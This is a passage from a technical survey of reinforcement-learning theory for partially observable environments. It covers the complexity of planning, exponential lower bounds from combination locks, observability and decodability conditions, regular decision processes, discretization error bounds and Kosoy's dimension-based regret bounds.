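Working out the policy in advance does not solve the problem, because the policy may be too large to write down. In the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning without Intractable Oracles?*, Moitra reports a theorem, proved with Golowich and Rohatgi, that some POMDPs have no approximately optimal policy with a description of polynomial size unless the exponential time hierarchy collapses. A standard assumption in complexity theory is that it does not collapse.

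Planning is easier when only small policies are considered, but it is still hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even computing the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, which also lies within PSPACE.

Exact planning over an infinite horizon is impossible in general. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy reaches a given value. This result does not rule out approximate planning when rewards are discounted. At γ = 0.99, rewards after the first 460 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight, so a planner could ignore them, but an exhaustive search over 460 steps is still computationally infeasible.

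### Learning an unknown POMDP

Learning in a POMDP can take exponentially many episodes even when planning is trivial. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) shows this with a family of POMDPs, each a combination lock that hides whether the agent has entered the right digits so far.

The lock has H steps, K actions, and a good and a bad state at each step. The agent starts in the good state. At each step, one correct action leads from the good state to the next good state, and every other action leads to the next bad state. From a bad state, every action leads to the next bad state. The agent sees only the step number, which is the same in both states. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε if every action was correct, and with probability 1/2 otherwise.

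An agent that knew the combination would enter it, but a learner gets no information until the last step. Even then, a sequence with one mistake gives the same results as a sequence with no correct actions. The problem is therefore equivalent to a bandit with Kᴴ options, one of which is better than the rest. With 2 actions and 30 steps, there are 2³⁰ sequences, or about 1.07 billion.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that the learner needs on the order of Kᴴ/ε² episodes to find the right sequence with probability above 2/3. The constant in their proof is 1/72, so for ε = 0.1 the learner needs about 1.5 billion episodes, or 47 years at one episode per second.

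If the agent could see whether it was in the good or the bad state, the same lock would be easy. Because there are only two actions, each mistake would reveal the right action for that step, so the agent would know the first 29 actions after at most 29 failed episodes. It would then need at most a few hundred more episodes to compare the two final actions.

The 30-step lock has only 60 states, unlike the password game, where the number of visible states multiplies with every digit. So no bound that is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps can hold for all finite POMDPs.

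The lower bound still holds if the agent knows that the best policy needs no memory, which is true of the lock because the step number is enough to choose the right action. It also holds if the agent has a list of Kᴴ functions, one of which correctly predicts the future reward from the history. It holds even when the transitions are deterministic, as they are in the lock.

Learning can require exponentially many samples even when the reward signal isn't faint. Jin and colleagues built combination-lock POMDPs with a small constant number of states and observations, in which the right action changes from step to step. Any algorithm needs on the order of Aᴴ⁻¹ samples, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps, to get within 1/4 of the best value with probability at least 1/2. With 2 actions and 30 steps, Aᴴ⁻¹ is about 537 million.

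The number of samples needed to learn a finite POMDP grows at most exponentially with the horizon. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) reports that algorithms from 2005 learn episodic POMDPs with a sample count that scales with Aᴴ. Roughly speaking, an agent that acts at random for H steps makes the same choices as any given deterministic policy about once in Aᴴ episodes, so random play eventually provides data on every such policy.

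These are worst cases, and Moitra points out that the observations in the hard examples contain no information about the state. Conditions that require informative observations can remove the exponential lower bound. Without such a condition, a finite number of hidden states is not enough for a useful guarantee.

### Without resets

The lock resets after every attempt. If it never did, and every wrong action were a trap that led permanently to a bad state, the agent would have a single attempt with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and more time would not improve that chance.

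Hidden states also create traps that a fully observed environment would not have. Suppose the panel has a lever that either swaps the two buttons or leaves them alone, with equal probability and no visible sign. The label still names the button that was originally correct. An agent that could see the wiring would lose almost nothing by pulling the lever, since it could press whichever button was now correct.

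An agent that relies on the label loses its information permanently. If its belief was 0.97 before it pulled the lever, it is 0.5 afterwards, and further readings can't change that because they only concern the original wiring. The change to the panel is reversible, since pulling the lever again may restore that wiring, but the agent can't tell whether it has. Its chance of reaching heaven has fallen from 97% to 50%.

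A guarantee without resets therefore has to cover both what information the agent can regain and which states it can return to. Jin and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm for POMDPs without resets that needs exponentially many samples in a horizon time. They note that this dependence is unavoidable without further restrictions.

Under such restrictions, researchers have proved regret bounds in the average-reward setting. In *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) obtained regret of order T^(2/3) · √(log T) after T steps. Their algorithm estimates the hidden dynamics from statistical patterns in the observations, which is possible only if the observations carry enough information about the state. They left open whether √T was achievable. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) reaches that rate, up to logarithmic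 factors, for an agent that already knows the observation model q and has to learn only how the hidden state changes. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 10,000 units of reward at the first rate and 1,000 at the second.

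## Choosing a condition on what the observations reveal

In the hardest POMDPs, the observations carry no information about the part of the state that matters. Researchers have proposed several conditions that exclude such cases. Some require every observation to give at least some information about the hidden state. Others assume that the agent sees the hidden states after each episode, or that the state is a fixed function of the history. An environment can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another, and a condition that makes planning feasible may not help with learning.

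### Different beliefs, different predictions

For example, a POMDP could have two hidden states and two observations. In state 1, the agent sees the first observation with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. In state 2, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. These two pairs of probabilities are the columns of the *emission matrix* Q.

An agent that believes it is in state 1 with probability b predicts the first observation with probability 0.8b + 0.3(1 − b), or 0.3 + 0.5b. Beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore lead to predictions of 0.75 and 0.35. The beliefs differ by 0.8 and the predictions by 0.4, and the matrix halves the difference between any two beliefs. If both columns were (0.8, 0.2), every belief would lead to the same prediction, and the agent could not tell from any observation which belief was closer to the truth.

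Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, call a POMDP *γ-observable* if its emission matrix at every step satisfies

‖Qb − Qb′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁

for all beliefs b and b′, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The example has γ = 0.5, and the matrix with equal columns has γ = 0. The two-button panel with a label that is right 85% of the time has γ = 0.7. A noisy sensor that reports the true state half the time, and a random state otherwise, has γ = 0.5 however many states there are.

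The combination lock fails the condition because its good and bad states look the same. The panel with a lever that may swap the buttons also fails, because the label names the original button whether or not the lever has swapped them.

Requiring every two states to look different is too weak a condition. Suppose state 1 always gives the first observation, state 2 always gives the second, and state 3 gives each half the time. An agent certain of state 3 makes the same prediction about the next observation as one evenly split between states 1 and 2. Golowich and colleagues showed that planning under this condition can still take more than quasi-polynomial time, assuming the *exponential time hypothesis*, a standard conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time.

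With three states and two observations, some such coincidence is unavoidable. Observability therefore requires at least as many observations as states. This rules out most mixtures of MDPs, because a mixture of N MDPs with S visible states has N × S hidden states but only S observations. The panel is an exception because its latest reading can count as an observation instead of as part of the state, which leaves only the wiring hidden. When an advisor is unsure which MDP it faces, its hypotheses are mixtures of MDPs, so observability does not cover them in general.

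The condition restricts only the observations, which is an advantage in practice. A designer often can't change how a system moves from state to state, but may be able to add or improve sensors.

### How old information fades

Suppose two agents watch the two-state system while it stays in state 1. One starts with a belief of 0.5 in state 1 and the other with 0.1. Ten typical observations, eight of the first kind and two of the second, multiply the odds of state 1 by (0.8/0.3)⁸ × (0.2/0.7)², or about 209, which raises the beliefs to 0.995 and 0.959. After twenty observations in the same proportions, both beliefs are above 0.999. The agents' initial disagreement then hardly matters, and neither does any earlier evidence that caused it. If the columns were equal, the beliefs would stay at 0.5 and 0.1.

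The rule that updates a belief is also known as a filter, and *filter stability* means that the filter forgets where it started. Observability guarantees this even when the state keeps changing. The argument measures the disagreement between two beliefs by their KL divergence, which is zero when they are equal. Transitions can't increase it, because both agents apply the same transition probabilities. An observation reduces it on average by exactly the divergence between the two predictions:

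expected divergence afterwards = divergence before − divergence between the predictions

The average here is over observations drawn according to the correct belief. If the correct belief is 0.5 and the other agent's is 0.1, their predictions for the first observation are 0.55 and 0.35, and the expected divergence falls from 0.511 to 0.428 after that observation. In an observable POMDP, agents that disagree about the state always disagree about the next observation, so each observation reduces their expected disagreement.

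Golowich and colleagues proved that if one agent starts with the correct belief and the other considers all S states equally likely, then after t steps

E‖b − b′‖₁ ≤ S · (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ

whatever policy chooses the actions. For γ = 0.5 and two states, the bound falls below 0.01 after 83 steps. For 1,000 states it takes 179 steps, because the time grows only with the logarithm of S. Earlier work had shown only polynomial decay, which would require an agent to remember a stretch of history polynomial in the length of the episode.

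### Planning with a short memory

A planner for an observable POMDP can therefore ignore everything older than some number of steps L. It assumes that all states were equally likely L steps ago and updates that belief using the actions and observations since then. As Moitra explains, this approximates the POMDP by a finite MDP whose states are windows of the last L actions and observations. Each step adds the newest action and observation to the window and drops the oldest. The planner can then work backwards from the last step, as in any finite MDP.

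To get within ε of the best value over H steps, this takes time

H · (OA)^(C · log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

where O and A are the numbers of observations and actions and C is a constant. For fixed γ this is *quasi-polynomial*, which means that the exponent grows only logarithmically (or as a power of the logarithm) with the size of the problem. For a problem of size n = 1,000, for example, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

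That is still far too slow to use directly. With 2 actions and 2 observations, there are about 10⁵⁰ windows of 83 steps. Golowich and colleagues also proved that the running time can't be made polynomial, even for constant γ, if the exponential time hypothesis holds. The result is more useful in practice for showing that a policy with limited memory can be nearly optimal, whereas for POMDPs in general, even a nearly optimal policy may be too large to write down.

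A weaker condition is enough for planning. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) calls a POMDP *ρ-decodable* if some rule guesses the state correctly from the current observation with probability at least ρ in every state. In the two-state example, an agent that guesses state 1 after the first observation and state 2 after the second is right 80% of the time in state 1 and 70% of the time in state 2, so the example is 0.7-decodable. If the agent randomly guesses state 2 one time in eleven when it sees the first observation, both rates become about 73%.

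Within about log(1/δ)/ρ steps, at least one guess is right with probability 1 − δ. Given the time of the latest right guess, the planner could start from that state and update on everything since. That time is unknown, so the planner keeps a probability for each possible time, along with the actions, observations and guesses in the window. Rounding these probabilities leaves a quasi-polynomial number of cases to plan for. The method does not require old information to fade, and the belief may still depend on the whole history.

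Every γ-observable POMDP is decodable, with ρ at least a constant times γ². Decodability is easier to check, because a linear programme finds the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard. Decodability can also hold when there are fewer observations than states. For example, if each observation can come from at most m states, an agent that guesses at random among them identifies the correct state with probability at least 1/m.

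However, decodability alone does not make a POMDP learnable. Guessing at random between the good and bad states of the combination lock is right half the time, so the lock has ρ = 1/2. Planning is easy for an agent that knows the combination, but a learner needs exponentially many episodes to find it.

### Learning from revealing observations

A learner has to collect data on every hidden state it can reach, without seeing which state it is in. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) solves this problem for observable POMDPs. Moitra outlines the method for the case where some policy can reach each hidden state at each step with reasonable probability.

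The agent starts with an approximate model of the first h steps. Each policy produces a distribution of observations at step h, and the agent looks for a small set of policies whose distributions can be combined, in weighted sums with bounded weights, to reproduce every other policy's distribution. Because the POMDP is observable, these policies must together visit every hidden state. If they missed one, their distributions could not reproduce that of a policy that visits it. The agent follows the selected policies to learn what happens between steps h and h + 1, then repeats this with the extended model.

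Moitra describes this as the first complete guarantee for learning POMDPs that doesn't require strong assumptions about the dynamics or an *oracle*, a subroutine assumed to solve a hard problem. Most other results bound only the number of episodes and rely on an oracle for the computation.

Jin and colleagues introduced a condition of this kind for learning in 2020. Their *α-revealing* condition requires at least as many observations as states and an emission matrix whose smallest singular value is at least α. The smallest singular value is the smallest factor by which the matrix can multiply the Euclidean length of a vector. It is 0.497 for the two-state example and 0 if the columns are equal.

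Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, extended the guarantee to some POMDPs with more states than observations. A single observation can't distinguish all beliefs in such a POMDP, so the agent needs several in a row. For example, it might see the digits of a hidden two-digit number one at a time. Their algorithm finds the POMDPs that fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and follows the optimal policy for whichever of them allows the highest expected reward. It needs only polynomially many episodes, but finding that POMDP is computationally hard.

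Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs*, replace this search with posterior sampling, drawing a new POMDP before each episode and leaving it to a planner to find the best policy for it. With no condition on the POMDP, the Bayesian regret over K episodes is at most of order

H² · √((S²A + SO) · (OA)ᴴ · K)

where H is the number of steps in an episode. The factor (OA)ᴴ makes the bound exponential in H. Some exponential dependence is unavoidable, because for every algorithm there is a learning problem with two states and two observations on which the regret is at least √(Aᴴ⁻¹K)/20, provided K is at least Aᴴ⁻¹. If the POMDP is α-revealing, the bound becomes polynomial:

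α⁻² · H^2.5 · S² · A^0.5 · O^1.5 · √((1 + SA/O) · K)

For two states, actions and observations, α = 0.5 and 30 steps, the polynomial bound becomes informative, meaning it falls below the total available reward, after about 330 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The general bound takes about 10²² episodes. The lower bound shows that a learner still loses 0.05 units of reward per episode on some POMDPs without the condition after 537 million episodes, so the condition's proven advantage at 30 steps is still small. With 60 steps, the polynomial bound becomes informative after 2.7 billion episodes, while the lower bound still gives a loss of 0.05 per episode on some POMDPs without the condition after 5.8 × 10¹⁷ episodes.

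α can also be misleading. If the sensor attaches a random number from 1 to 100 to every observation, the observations are just as informative and γ stays the same. But α is divided by 10 and the number of observations is multiplied by 100, so the polynomial bound becomes nearly 60,000 times larger. An unhelpful bound may therefore come from how the designer encodes the observations.

In experiments, Tang and colleagues used an approximate planner and approximate probabilities. One test was a ten-step version of Tiger, a standard problem in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. The agent had to learn one unknown number that determines how reliable its hearing is. Over 20 runs for each of three true values of this number, regret grew roughly in proportion to √K. The theorem allows for an approximate planner but adds its errors to the regret, so a planner that loses 0.01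 in every episode adds regret that grows linearly with the number of episodes. The bound is Bayesian rather than frequentist.

### Seeing the hidden states afterwards

Some learners can find out the hidden states only after an episode ends. In *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) study an agent that sees the full sequence of hidden states after each training episode. The agent acts only on observations, both during and after training, and the benchmark is the best policy that does the same.

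A robot might train in a simulator that records the exact position of every object, then work in a real room with only a camera. A data centre scheduler assigns a job to a server before the job's running time is known, but can record that time once the job finishes. Seeing the hidden states after each failed attempt would also make the 30-step combination lock easy, because the agent would learn where it first went wrong. In poker, by contrast, players who fold usually don't show their cards, so their opponents don't learn the hidden state even after the hand ends.

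The algorithm that Lee and colleagues propose counts how often each hidden state occurred and how often the agent took each action there. From these counts it estimates the transition and observation probabilities. It adds a bonus to the reward in rarely visited states, so that the planner has a reason to explore them, and then asks the planner for the best policy based on observations. The number of episodes needed to get within ε of the benchmark is at most of order

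(SOH⁵ + SAH⁴)/ε²

This bound doesn't depend on γ or α, so it holds even if the observations carry no information. For 10 states, 10 observations, 5 actions and 20 steps, the bound for getting within 1 unit of the best total reward is about 328 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lee and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order SO/ε², which is 100 in this example. The two bounds depend on S and O in the same way but differ greatly in how they depend on H.

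The factor SO reflects the need to learn how likely each observation is in each state. The agent needs these probabilities to infer the state later, when it is no longer revealed. For this reason, a learner that sees the hidden states immediately during training has no significant statistical advantage in theory over one that sees them after each episode. Seeing the states in hindsight doesn't make planning easier, and the bound assumes an exact planner.

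### Regular decision processes

In a T-maze, the agent starts at one end of a corridor and has to turn towards a goal at the other end. Its first observation shows which way the goal lies, and after that every cell of the corridor looks the same. The maze is not observable in the sense of Golowich and colleagues, because each corridor cell looks the same whichever way the goal lies. As *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) points out, no memory of a fixed number of recent steps can model the maze. Yet the agent only has to remember which way the goal lies and keep track of its own position.

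The maze is a *regular decision process* (RDP), in which a finite automaton reads the history and its current state determines the probabilities of what happens next. Kosoy proposed the same model under the name *unifilar MDP*. The environment draws an observation at random from a distribution that depends on the current state and action. The state, action and observation together determine the next state. An agent that knows the automaton can always work out the state from the history, so it can plan as in a finite MDP. Otherwise, the agent has to learn which features of the history matter.

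Conversely, the two-button panel is observable but not an RDP, because no finite automaton can keep its unlimited tally of label readings.

Testing every possible automaton is infeasible. With 10 states, 2 actions and 2 observations, there are 10⁴⁰ ways to choose the next-state function. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a regret bound by Ortner and colleagues for an agent that must choose among candidate state representations, but the bound grows with the number of candidates. Kosoy expects that number to be something like doubly exponential for real-world agents, which would make the bound extremely weak.

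Ronca and De Giacomo (2021) proved in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in parameters that describe the process. Algorithms for RDPs typically reconstruct the automaton first, by grouping histories that have the same consequences. Two of the parameters measure how hard this is. *Reachability* is how likely a uniformly random policy is to reach each state of the automaton. *Distinguishability* is how much the possible futures differ between states.

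A short T-maze has good reachability, because an agent moving at random will often get to the end. The combination lock is also an RDP, since the actions so far determine whether the agent is in the good state. But at 30 steps, an agent acting at random has one chance in 537 million of still being in the good state for the last action, so a bound polynomial in the inverse of that probability is useless. Kosoy calls the reachability assumption an interesting starting point, but clearly insufficiently general. Random behaviour rarely completes any long task, so the assumption excludes most of the environments where exploration is difficult.

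Later work has relaxed the dependence on distinguishability. Earlier algorithms compare two states by the probabilities of individual sequences of future events. If an agent picks at random between two moves, each sequence of ten moves has a probability of 1/1,024, so two states that differ only at the end of such sequences look almost the same. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* instead compares the probabilities of sets of sequences, described by simple patterns such as "a reward comes after a left turn". When simple patterns can tell the states apart, its algorithm needs exponentially less data.

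The algorithm also saves memory by storing approximate counts compactly. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes*, a 2025 conference paper, uses the same two techniques. Both papers concern *offline* learning, in which the agent gets a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't explore. Whoever collects the data therefore has to make sure that the episodes reach the states a good policy needs to visit.

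### Guarantees without resets

All the learning guarantees above rely on episodes. Observability doesn't restrict the transitions, so an observable POMDP can contain traps. The panel has γ = 0.7, but the wrong button still leads to hell, and the agent gets out only because a new episode begins.

Observability rules out the permanent loss of information that the lever causes. If the label always named the button that was currently correct, the agent could pull the lever and then read the label again. An agent that knows an observable POMDP also doesn't need a reset to correct a wrong initial belief, because the observations will correct it. But without a reset, the agent may still be unable to return to a better state, and an agent that doesn't know the POMDP can't compute its belief.

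Tang and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Jahromi and colleagues that applies posterior sampling without resets. If there are finitely many candidate POMDPs, the regret after T steps is of order log T, under further assumptions. In general it is of order T^(2/3), but only if the agent can estimate the transition probabilities by a method that converges at a specified rate. Tang and colleagues object that finding such a method is often one of the main difficulties of learning a POMDP, and that some of the other assumptions can't be verified.

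The T^(2/3) bound of Xiong and colleagues comes with an estimation method, but it requires both the transition matrices and the emission matrix to have full rank. Full rank for the transition matrices means that different beliefs about the current state must lead to different beliefs about the next state, which fails if some action sends two states to the same next state. The 2025 bound of order √T requires a known emission matrix, which is plausible for a sensor that an engineer has calibrated but less so for an agent that has to learn what its observations mean.

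Kosoy asked for an algorithm that learns regular decision processes without resets when the agent can get from any state to any other. Its regret should scale with the number of states, the number of actions and the diameter. Password games rule out a bound polynomial in these three quantities. An automaton for a 20-digit game needs only 40 states, because it tracks just the agent's position in the password and whether the digits so far are right. A polynomial bound would therefore need another parameter, such as reachability, or a benchmark that treats the password as a matter of chance.

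## Choosing geometric constraints on continuous states and beliefs

The finite-MDP bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a robot whose position and speed can take infinitely many values, or for an agent that treats its beliefs as states. But a robot that has braked 2.00 metres from a wall has learned something about braking at 2.01 metres. A *geometric constraint* is an assumption about distance, continuity, shape or dimension that lets experience in one state count as evidence about others. Plaut and colleagues assume one such constraint, local generalization.

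If nearby states behave alike, a designer can divide the space into cells and plan as if each cell were a single state. This works when the space has few dimensions, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Another approach measures how many ways the hypotheses can differ, which may be small even when there are many states.

### Lipschitz and Feller-continuous transitions

Suppose that each state is a point in the unit cube of d dimensions, and that the distance |x − y| between two states is their largest difference in any coordinate. The MDP is *Lipschitz* if there are constants L_r and L_p such that, for all states x and y and every action a,

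|r(x, a) − r(y, a)| ≤ L_r · |x − y|

W(p(· | x, a), p(· | y, a)) ≤ L_p · |x − y|

W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If an action moves a robot exactly 0.1 to the right, a robot starting at 0.50 ends at 0.60, and one starting at 0.51 ends at 0.61. The outcomes are still 0.01 apart, so L_p is 1. When L_p is greater than 1, small differences can grow. With L_p = 1.1, a difference of 0.001 can grow to 1 in 73 steps.

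*Weak Feller continuity* is less demanding. It requires the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state to vary continuously with the current state. This rules out jumps but doesn't limit how fast that value can change. Both conditions usually come with the assumption that the space is compact, so that finitely many cells of any given size can cover it.

### How much a grid loses

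A planner can divide the cube into cells with sides of length δ and pick one representative state in each. The cells become the states of a finite MDP, and each cell takes its rewards and transition probabilities from its representative.

The error depends on how much the best achievable value varies within a cell. Let L_V be the most that the total discounted reward can change per unit of distance. Between two states a unit apart, the immediate reward differs by at most L_r, and the discounted future value by at most γ · L_p · L_V. Therefore L_V = L_r + γ · L_p · L_V, which gives

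L_V = L_r / (1 − γL_p)

provided that γL_p is less than 1. Replacing a state by its representative changes the estimated value by at most L_V · δ. The planner makes this error at every step, so the errors add up to at most L_V · δ/(1 − γ). A policy based on values with an error of e can lose up to 2e/(1 − γ) in total reward. On the scale where the best possible value is 1, this means

loss ≤ 2 · L_r · δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_p))

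Kara and Yüksel survey results of this kind in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* and give the same bound in terms of total cost. They report that under weak Feller continuity alone, the loss still goes to zero as the cells shrink, but with no explicit rate, so a designer knows that a fine enough grid exists but not how fine it must be.

A grid with cells of side 0.1 has 1,000 cells in three dimensions and ten billion in ten. Even this grid may be too coarse. With γ = 0.9 and L_r = L_p = 1, the bound is 200δ, so at δ = 0.1 it is 20, although no policy can lose more than 1. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the cells must have side 0.0005, which requires 8 billion cells in three dimensions and about 10³³ in ten. A much coarser grid may work well in a particular problem, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

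### Learning on a grid

An agent that doesn't know the MDP faces another difficulty, because the cells are not the states of an exact MDP. The chance of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the agent is. An algorithm like UCRL2 would therefore have to widen its error margins by an amount proportional to δ, and more data would not remove this part of the error.

The UCRL2 bound grows with the number of cells, δ⁻ᵈ, so the regret after T steps is of order

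δ⁻ᵈ · √T + δ · T

ignoring the other factors. The two terms are equal when δ = T^(−1/(2d+2)), which gives regret of order T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)). This is the same rate that Plaut and colleagues obtained for an agent that asks for help. To bring the average regret per step down to 0.1, the agent needs about 100 million steps in three dimensions and 10²² in ten.

*Q-learning* is a simpler method. The agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state, and it can use a cell, or any other finite summary of its history, in place of the state. Kara and Yüksel report that the estimates converge even if the summary doesn't behave like the state of an MDP, provided that the long-run frequencies of what the agent encounters stabilize and every combination of summary and action keeps recurring.

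The limit is the solution of an approximate MDP built from those frequencies. The frequencies, and therefore the solution, depend on how the agent explores. The theorem establishes convergence but gives no regret bound.

### Dividing the space of beliefs

The same method applies to a known POMDP, because a planner can divide the space of beliefs into cells. But the updated belief doesn't always depend continuously on the previous one. Suppose a stationary object is at 0.2 or 0.499 with equal probability, and a sensor reports whether it is above or below 0.5. The sensor always reports "below", so the belief stays the same. If the second possible position is 0.501 instead, the sensor reveals where the object is. The two initial beliefs are 0.001 apart in Wasserstein distance, but after one observation they are about 0.15 apart.

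Random noise can remove such jumps. Kara and Yüksel give two sets of conditions under which the belief MDP is weak Feller continuous. The first requires that the hidden state's transitions are weakly continuous and that the observation probabilities vary continuously in *total variation*, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Smooth sensor noise makes the observation probabilities vary this way. The second requires that the transition probabilities vary continuously in total variation and that the observations don't depend directly on the action. Smooth noise in the object's motion is then enough, even with the threshold sensor.

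An explicit error bound requires the belief MDP to be Lipschitz. For finitely many hidden states, all at distance 1 from one another, a theorem in the survey gives the constant

K = α · (3 − 2c)/2

Here α is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of two hidden states under the same action. The constant c measures how much the observations overlap, from 0 if some pair of states has no observations in common to 1 if every state gives the same observation probabilities. The grid bound then holds with K in place of L_p, so γK must be less than 1.

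In the earlier POMDP whose first observation has probability 0.8 in one state and 0.3 in the other, c is 0.5. If the hidden state switches with probability 0.3 at each step, α and K are both 0.8. With γ = 0.9, a planner can guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 by dividing the possible beliefs into 715 intervals.

The two-button panel does not meet the condition. Its wiring never changes, so α is 2, and its 85%-accurate label gives c = 0.3. K is therefore 2.4, and the bound holds only for γ below about 0.42. To meet the condition at γ = 0.99, the buttons would have to swap with a probability between 29% and 71% at every step. In effect, the condition requires the hidden state's influence on later states to fade quickly, which excludes many of the problems where remembering the past is useful.

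More informative observations also increase K, by up to a factor of three, because they move beliefs further. Under observability, by contrast, more informative observations help the planner by making old information irrelevant.

The number of cells is also a problem for beliefs, because the dimension of the belief space grows with the number of hidden states. One possible grid contains all beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of some fraction, chosen so that every belief is within 0.1 of a grid point. For 4 hidden states, 286 grid points are enough. For 11 states the grid needs about 473 million, and for 100 states about 10⁸⁹. If the hidden state is continuous, the belief space has infinitely many dimensions.

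Kara and Yüksel also describe planning with a window of recent actions and observations instead of a grid of beliefs. In the two-state example with two actions, their bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 with a window of 12 steps. There are about 34 million such windows, far more than the 715 intervals. However, the number of windows doesn't depend directly on the number of hidden states, so windows can take less computation than a grid when there are many states and old information fades quickly.

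### Defining states by their predictions

Kosoy's closest approach to a geometric condition on POMDPs concerns the shape of the state space. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) considers agents that care about things they don't directly observe, such as a donor who will never meet the people a donation saves. The natural model is a POMDP whose reward depends on the hidden state.

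This model can be impossible to learn even without traps. Suppose one of two actions always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent sees the same observation in both and never sees the reward. No experiment can reveal which action is better, because the model assigns different rewards to states that have no observable differences.

Kosoy therefore replaces the hidden states with *instrumental states*. An instrumental state consists of the probability of every future sequence of observations for every way the agent might act. With two actions and two observations, the possible predictions for a single step form a square whose coordinates are the probabilities of the first observation after each action.

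The predictions for n steps form a polytope, a flat-faced shape in many dimensions. Over an unlimited future, the instrumental states form a compact convex space, in which the point midway between two states represents a fair coin toss between them. Kosoy measures distance by comparing predictions n steps ahead and multiplying the difference by λⁿ, where λ is less than 1, so later differences count less.

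The geometric condition is that the reward is continuous on this space and that its value for a mixture is the average of its values for the parts. Kosoy proved that this condition holds exactly when some experiment always ends and gives the right reward on average. If the reward is also Lipschitz, at least one such experiment has bounded expected length.

Kosoy illustrates the idea with an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box. The agent can open a shutter to count them, but this ruins the work. The reward meets the condition because the agent can estimate it by opening the shutter, although doing so all the time would be foolish.

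This condition restricts the reward but not the transitions. The space is also far too large for a grid. With two actions and two observations, the predictions have 2 dimensions for one step, 10 for two steps, 42 for three and 699,050 for ten.

### Measuring how hypotheses differ

Counting cells can overstate how much an agent has to learn, because it treats each cell as a separate learning problem. If a robot slips with the same unknown probability on all million squares of a warehouse floor, slips on one square are evidence about every other square, however far away.

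Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the *eluder dimension* to capture this in bandit problems, and Ian Osband and Van Roy extended it to reinforcement learning. Let each hypothesis f predict a next-state distribution f(x) for every state-action pair x. A pair x *depends* on earlier pairs x₁, …, xₙ if any two hypotheses f and f′ that nearly agree on the earlier pairs must also nearly agree on x:

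if Σₖ ‖f(xₖ) − f′(xₖ)‖² ≤ ε², then ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖² ≤ ε²

The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no pair depends on those before it, at some precision ε′ ≥ ε. Roughly, it is the number of times an agent can fit its past data and still make a prediction error larger than ε′.

In the warehouse, the eluder dimension is 1, because two hypotheses that agree about one square agree about all of them. If each square had its own unrelated slip probability, the dimension would be at least a million. It is also about a million for the password game with 20 digits, because ruling out one password reveals almost nothing about the rest. The eluder dimension therefore reflects a difficulty that the length of the environment's description does not measure.

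### Kosoy's dimensional regret bound

Osband and Van Roy's bound was for episodic learning. In 2018, Kosoy adapted their method to an agent that gets no resets. The agent uses posterior sampling and draws a new hypothesis at fixed intervals. As γ approaches 1, its average regret under the prior is at most of order

span · D_L · √(D_E · (D_M + 1) · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ)))

The span is the largest difference in accumulated reward between two starting states under any hypothesis. D_E is a version of the eluder dimension.

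D_M is the *Minkowski–Bouligand dimension*, which measures how quickly the number of hypotheses needed to approximate the class grows as the approximation becomes finer. It is 0 for a finite class and 1 for the warehouse, where only one number is unknown.

The *local dimension* D_L is the largest number of linearly independent next-state distributions that the hypotheses allow for any single state-action pair. In the warehouse it is 2, because the robot either moves as intended or stays where it is.

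The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. For a class of N hypotheses, D_L is at most N and D_E is at most N(N − 1)/2. With 10 hypotheses and a span of 10, the bound falls below 0.1 when the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) reaches about 930 million steps, ignoring a constant, whether there are a thousand states or ten billion. With ten billion states, 5 actions and a diameter of 10, the UCRL2 bound would take 5 × 10²⁴ steps to reach the same average regret, though it holds in every such MDP, not only on average over 10 hypotheses.

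The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. It assumes finitely many states, all visible, and a reward that is a known function of the state. Every hypothesis must also be free of traps in the strong sense that the same long-run average reward is achievable from every starting state. The bound describes the limit as γ approaches 1. Kosoy notes that the proof also yields a bound for a fixed γ, but a convoluted one.

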